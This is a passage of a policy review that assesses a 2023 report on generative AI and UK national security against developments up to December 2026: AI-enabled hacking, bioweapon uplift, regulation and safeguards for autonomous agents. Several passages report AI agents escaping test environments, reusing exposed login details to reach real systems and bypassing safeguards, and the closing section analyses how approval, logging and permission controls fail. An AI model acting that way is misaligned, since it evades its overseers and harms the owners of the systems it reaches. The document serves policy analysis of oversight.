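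Finding an unknown weakness is also different from inventing a new kind of attack, which the 2023 report asked about. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, saying that the risk had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because AI had made it possible to discover and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale. The 2023 question is still open, but Janjeva and colleagues were probably wrong to treat it as the most serious long-term worry, because an old kind of attack becomes a different problem when a machine can carry it out in an afternoon for $50.

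### Forecasts about biological weapons

Annex B broadly agreed with the 2023 report that the need for hands-on skill would limit how much AI could help novices with biochemical weapons. It put the chance that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks at at least 95%. But it warned that barriers such as the need for practical know-how had been falling, and that AI could speed this up.

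AISI's uplift study assessed only written plans, but a 2025 trial by Active Site tested what novices could do in a laboratory and found no clear benefit from using LLMs. The forecast therefore held for at least two years.

The reasoning behind it has held up less well. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the novices' only obstacle, and models from 2026 give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) disputes the other half of the argument, claiming that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is informed opinion, based on the team's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years rather than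 on a trial. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be a better way to settle the question.

AISI's latest published work on chemistry and biology relates to one of the 2024 paper's inflection points, the combination of LLMs with specialised AI tools. Scientists use such tools to predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules, and some developers withhold details of how their tools work, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test of whether coding agents can recreate a tool from limited public information. The more they can do so, the less protection keeping a tool private offers. AISI expects agents to get better at this.

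### Which warning comes first

One way to watch for danger is to decide in advance which abilities would be alarming and act when a model shows them. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. While GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for the model. Such thresholds give people time to act, because a developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

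The rival view is that what AI models can do is a poor guide to the harm they will cause, and that officials should look for evidence that malicious people are adopting the technology. This approach guards against exaggerated alarm. For example, Soice and colleagues based their 2023 warning about pandemic pathogens on what chatbots could tell students, but the novices in the laboratory two years later got no clear benefit from AI.

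Hacking is the best area for comparing the two because both kinds of evidence exist. In mid-2024, evidence of adoption suggested limited danger, which seems to have been correct. But Mercer and Watson's indicator was narrow. By their own figures, 75% of the intrusions detected in the previous year involved no malware, so a count of new malware would miss most of the ways AI might help an attacker. They also cited a Microsoft report on five known hostile groups that were already using LLMs to write or fix scripts.

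In 2026 the capability tests gave an earlier warning than public evidence of adoption. Claude Mythos Preview passed AISI's test in April, and in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes GCHQ, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Horne's warning on 3 November came with much the same caveat. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This public evidence came seven months after the April test and about two months after the rise began.

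The NCSC said, however, that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, using tools that gave them no new capability, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access. These attacks differed from those the tests had pointed to, and none of them required a model that can break into Zero Energy. An organisation that read only the test results might have prepared for highly skilled AI hackers when it urgently needed to install its updates. The 2024 paper is strongest here, because evidence about real methods was a better guide to what to do.

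Thresholds also depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network simulations but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so GPT-6 Astra looks like a small improvement on the first test and a large one on the second. The NCSC is now responding to both kinds of evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result, without waiting for someone to attack them with such a model.

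The case for acting on capability, before there is evidence of use, is much stronger in biology. Hackers attack so many organisations that officials can watch a technique spread from one incident to the next, but the first successful biological attack could be a catastrophe. Intelligence agencies have traditionally looked for visible signs of preparation, such as unusual purchases or suspicious laboratory activity. GNET (2026) argues that generative AI leaves the physical constraints in place but changes where and how the early steps happen. If more of the preparation happens in private conversations with a chatbot, there is less for anyone to notice. Some false alarms would be acceptable in exchange for earlier warning. It makes more sense to act on evidence of use with fraud and propaganda, because cases are plentiful.

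AISI's monitoring of ordinary use could shorten the delay, because evidence like its March 2026 study of AI agent tools can appear well before a crime report. But it is hard to infer intent from this evidence, since tools for moving files or making payments are useful for both legitimate work and theft.

Some incidents have no malicious actor to monitor. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. No one could have predicted these break-ins by asking about motive and readiness to adopt, because the people running the models were testing their safety.

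## Rules for society and for the government's own use of AI

Testing and monitoring can reveal a danger, but they don't oblige anyone to act. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to extend existing laws to generative AI before writing AI-specific ones, and to ban the technology only in a few settings, such as nuclear command. They also proposed rules for the government's own analysts and AI agents. Starting with existing law was sensible in 2023, and it still suits harm that people do with a finished product. It is much less convincing for frontier developers, because some of the most alarming incidents in 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved.

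### The case for existing law

The main reason was that legislation is slow. The government first proposed the Online Safety Bill in 2019, and the House of Lords approved it only in September 2023. AI changes within months, so Parliament could easily pass a law against flaws that developers had already fixed. Models were also too widespread to control like plutonium, since anyone could run a capable one on a personal computer. One government interviewee thought regulating open models in Britain alone would have little effect. Officials who waited for a "magic new set of laws" might also put off simpler measures.

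One interviewee gave the example of a person who gets a job with a CV that a chatbot made up. The applicant is responsible for the lie and cannot pass the liability on, so the case doesn't require a new law.

But this is an easy case, with one liar and one victim. Suppose a council buys fraud-detection software that one company built on another company's model, and the software wrongly flags a family. The family may not know that AI was involved, and the council and the two companies can blame one another. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists uncertain liability and the difficulty of identifying the cause among the problems with existing protections. Janjeva and colleagues, who had no dedicated legal expertise, did not work through a case like this.

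Some of their own evidence also supports new legislation. One industry interviewee said banks were holding back AI they expected to raise productivity, because they did not know how it would fit with financial regulation. A clear new law might have burdened those banks less than this uncertainty did.

### Three goals from an earlier guide

The report's three policy goals are to make AI systems more visible and better understood, to promote good practice, and to create incentives and enforce regulation. They come from *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues that CETaS published in August 2023 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. Gausen did not co-write the guide.

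The August guide was more open to controls on developers. It suggested exploring licences, which could depend on the computing power used in training or on capability test results. Since a licensing system could take years to build, the government might begin by registering the developers training the most sophisticated LLMs, much as companies that handle civilian nuclear material have to register. The guide also raised the possibility of making developers liable for harm.

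Four months later, the report kept the goal of enforcement but recommended none of these measures. It relied more on "signalling and reporting", which includes watermarks, disclosure of AI use, and testing before release. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledged that paraphrasing a text can remove its watermark, and that researchers at the University of Maryland had shown that people could add one to a genuine image to make it look artificial.

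### Red lines

A red line rules out a use of AI in advance, whatever its benefits. Janjeva and colleagues supported red lines where AI might take an irreversible action without direct human oversight. Interviewees said some situations require "perfect trust", such as nuclear command and control, where even a small chance of error outweighs any gain in efficiency. The August guide had already said that humans should stay in control of the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. Janjeva and colleagues added that the same argument might apply to policing and criminal justice.

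Some interviewees thought operational staff in defence and security already understood these limits. Others worried that more senior officials, who have to find savings or "an edge" over rivals, might see safeguards as an obstacle.

Wider bans had less support. One industry interviewee thought it counterproductive to impose a ban that might later become indefensible, and preferred standards that change with the technology. Janjeva and colleagues agreed, provided that signalling and reporting worked well. That condition has not been met, because testing before release is still voluntary and the American government was able to interrupt it in autumn 2026. By the report's reasoning, the case for wider bans is therefore stronger now than in 2023. A ban could also have a review date, which would address much of the interviewee's objection.

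Even the narrow red lines are not entirely clear. A rule that a human must authorise a nuclear launch doesn't settle whether an LLM may summarise the warning data for that human, who may have only a few minutes to decide. The report recognised that AI advice could shorten the time for decisions, and said leaders should keep human ways of de-escalating a crisis.

### The case for binding rules on developers

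Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the Commons committee that covers business and science. When it opened an inquiry into AI security risks in October 2026, he argued that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The following month, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. These include having no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting, no power to stop dangerous activity, and no controls on how developers train models and use them internally.

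The last of these is the best argument for new law. British regulators mostly deal with how people use a product in a particular field, such as medicine or finance. If a developer's unreleased model escapes from a test, or helps build a more dangerous successor, there may be no product and no user, so it is unclear which regulator would step in. AISI raised the second possibility in a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was accelerating development, and that how far it would go was highly uncertain (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

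Others have reached similar conclusions. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer called for AI principles to have a statutory footing and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that considers the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

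The report's reasons for waiting are weaker for rules of this kind. A law that requires developers to report serious incidents does not go out of date when a new model appears. The August guide suggested that legislation could refer to regularly updated expert opinion, so that the technical details could change without a new act. Legislation is slow, which is also a reason to start early. Three years have passed since the report, almost as long as the Online Safety Bill took.

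The wide availability of models is a good argument against trying to control every user, but only a few companies train the most advanced ones. The argument is stronger once a developer releases an open model. Checks before release would help, although Britain could not impose them on a foreign developer that ignored its law.

It is harder to judge whether work on a new law would have delayed other measures. AISI grew quickly without legislation, which supports Janjeva and colleagues' argument. But officials did not set up the register of system cards, even though it needed no legislation and there was no AI bill to delay it.

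### UK policy from 2024 to December 2026

Rishi Sunak's government took much the same view as the report. Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", according to the Institute for Government. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI White Paper, the government left existing regulators to apply common principles without a new statute. It also accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding requirements. That May, a Commons committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

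Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. By December 2026 it had not introduced a dedicated AI bill.

Ministers seemed to keep the option open in autumn 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes that experts also still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

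On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers more than AI, and the rules around it. The aim was to protect essential services from AI-related risks, including AI systems that evade human control. Ministers would also consider how organisations should report near misses. Smith (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the government then tabled a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

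This is close to what Janjeva and colleagues recommended, since it adds AI to a cybersecurity law. If the clause became law as Smith describes it, Britain would gain some of the powers Byrne wants without passing an AI act. But a power that ministers may choose to use is weaker than a duty on every developer, especially when using the power might offend the American government.

In December the government became more firmly opposed to a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it wanted international agreement first and hoped to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get common standards. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new law on frontier AI and a legal duty to allow independent testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country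 could pass'*, quotes his fear that Britain might regulate and then lose access to frontier models.

Reynolds has a better argument than those in the 2023 report. The government's own pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its systems, so losing access to it would weaken Britain's defences. Officials also feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether that works depends on how much developers value the British market, and neither side has shown what developers would do.

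The August guide favoured the opposite order, arguing that Britain would be better placed to persuade other countries to adopt measures it had already tried and evaluated at home. It also warned that competition between countries gives companies leverage to extract concessions from governments eager for their investment. Reynolds's concern about access is arguably an example of that leverage. A modest duty to report incidents would be a reasonable first test, because it would give developers little reason to withhold a model.

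### Election campaigns and abuse-image models

Janjeva and colleagues recommended that the Electoral Commission and Ofcom, the communications regulator, develop rules on political parties' use of generative AI before the next general election. Parties would have to document certain uses with the Commission. The report did not specify which, but a sensible rule might exempt a machine-translated leaflet and cover an AI-generated video of an opponent. Janjeva and colleagues also wanted Ofcom to teach the public how easy it had become to fake a well-known politician.

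No such rules were in force when the UK voted in July 2024, though some older laws applied. The Elections Act 2022 requires much digital campaign material to name its promoter, whether or not AI helped make it, and a 1983 law prohibits certain false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. But a voter who learns who promoted a video still does not know whether the events in it happened. The Electoral Commission has no general power over the content of campaign material, so binding rules would probably have needed Parliament. They would also have missed anonymous accounts, and the evidence from 2024 does not suggest that parties' undisclosed use of AI changed the result.

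The second proposal was for the Home Office to clarify the law on models trained on child abuse images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 already covers artificial abuse images that look like photographs, so generating one is an offence. A model is different because its file may contain no images. Janjeva and colleagues wanted clearer instructions on the legal status of these models and of people who exchange them. They also wanted guidance on cases where someone misuses a system that was not trained on such images.

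Official guidance can explain a criminal offence but cannot create one. In February 2025 the government's Crime and Policing Bill proposed making it a specific offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child abuse images. In November 2025 the government also proposed letting authorised testers check whether models could produce such images, since the existing law made that testing legally risky. The old law therefore covered the images well but dealt badly with the models and hindered safety work. A short amendment was a much better remedy than guidance or a general AI act.

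In his October speech Narayan said that he had also banned the use of AI to create intimate images of adults without their consent. Amending the law one harm at a time works when people agree on what the harm is and can identify the offender.

### Warnings for intelligence analysts

Janjeva and colleagues expected LLMs to help intelligence analysts with routine work, such as summarising documents and suggesting explanations that a team had overlooked. They cited advice from GCHQ's chief data scientist and Richard Carter to treat an LLM as an "extremely junior analyst", whose work a more experienced colleague must check. They also cited research suggesting that people take fluent language as a sign of competence and so are reluctant to challenge a well-written answer.

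The report therefore recommended that software for the security services display explicit warnings about the accuracy and reliability of its output, and that users be trained. An analyst who sees the same general warning above every answer will probably stop reading it. A date beside each figure would have immediately exposed the outdated follower count in the report's own trial, while a warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not have helped much.

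### Data that a warrant no longer covers

British agencies collect some digital intelligence under warrants that expire, after which they must delete the information from their systems. Janjeva and colleagues pointed out that this is much harder if a model has been trained on it.

Suppose an agency uses a six-month warrant to collect 40,000 messages from a smuggling gang. It stores them in a database and uses them to train an LLM, so that analysts can ask about the gang's slang and contacts. When the warrant expires, a technician can delete the database records in minutes, but the model has no matching records to delete, because each message slightly changed many of the numbers that produce its answers, and the effects of different messages overlap. A year later, the model might still give an analyst the name of the gang's van driver.

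The surest remedy is to retrain a copy of the model saved before the messages were added, using the data the agency is still allowed to keep. If the agency had trained the model on data collected under 30 warrants that expired on different dates, it might have to do this 30 times.

The report suggested research into machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on the 40,000 messages. This could be far cheaper than retraining, but it is hard to prove that it has worked. The model might refuse to name the driver when asked directly, then use his name in a story about smugglers. The most convincing check is to compare the model with one retrained without the messages, but that requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

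Keeping the messages out of training would often be simpler. The agency could leave them in the database and let the model search it when an analyst asks a question. Deleting the records would then remove the model's access to them, though the agency would still need to delete any answers the analysts had saved.

Buying a model creates a different problem because developers train LLMs on huge amounts of internet data. One industry interviewee warned that using such a model "could be a disaster" for an agency's legal compliance. Unlearning is less useful here because the agency does not know exactly what personal information the model contains.

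### Requirements for autonomous agents

Janjeva and colleagues thought that teams of agents could eventually process public information around the clock and suggest leads to human analysts. But they doubted that agents understood risk well enough to avoid serious mistakes. They proposed that any agent commissioned by the security services should have a human in the loop, keep a record of its actions and decisions, and carry warnings about its output. Its designers should write down what it could do in the worst case and follow guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) on systems with too many functions, permissions or freedoms. They wanted the services to encourage the same practices in industry and among open-source developers.

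Incidents in 2026 severely tested these ideas. According to *Guardrails for growth*, AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The year's incidents included escapes by AISI's own agents.

Human approval is hard to apply when an agent takes many steps, because a person asked to approve each one will soon approve them without reading them. If the person approves only the important steps, somebody has to know in advance which those are. Logging in with exposed credentials, as several models did that summer, can look like an ordinary step. Approval is more practical at a fixed boundary, such as any connection outside the test network. The boundary also needs a technical block, because an agent that finds another way out may not ask for approval.

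Records are essential for working out what an agent did, but they prevent nothing unless a person or another program reads them as the agent works. AISI's agents acted for a sustained period, which suggests that nobody noticed quickly enough. The records must also be stored where the agent cannot alter them.

Writing down the worst case might have been the easiest safeguard. For an agent trying to hack a simulated company, the obvious worst case is that it hacks a real one. Writing this down helps only if the designers then change something, for example by removing the agent's internet access. That is why OWASP's advice to limit permissions looks like the most important of the requirements. It reduces the harm an agent can do even when its supervisor is slow or mistaken.

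The report did not recommend that organisations share what they learned from failures, although the August guide had proposed systematic collection of AI incidents. The Cabinet Office is now working on near-miss reporting, and AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government expects a major incident of this kind to develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies it normally plans for, which would leave very little time for human approval.
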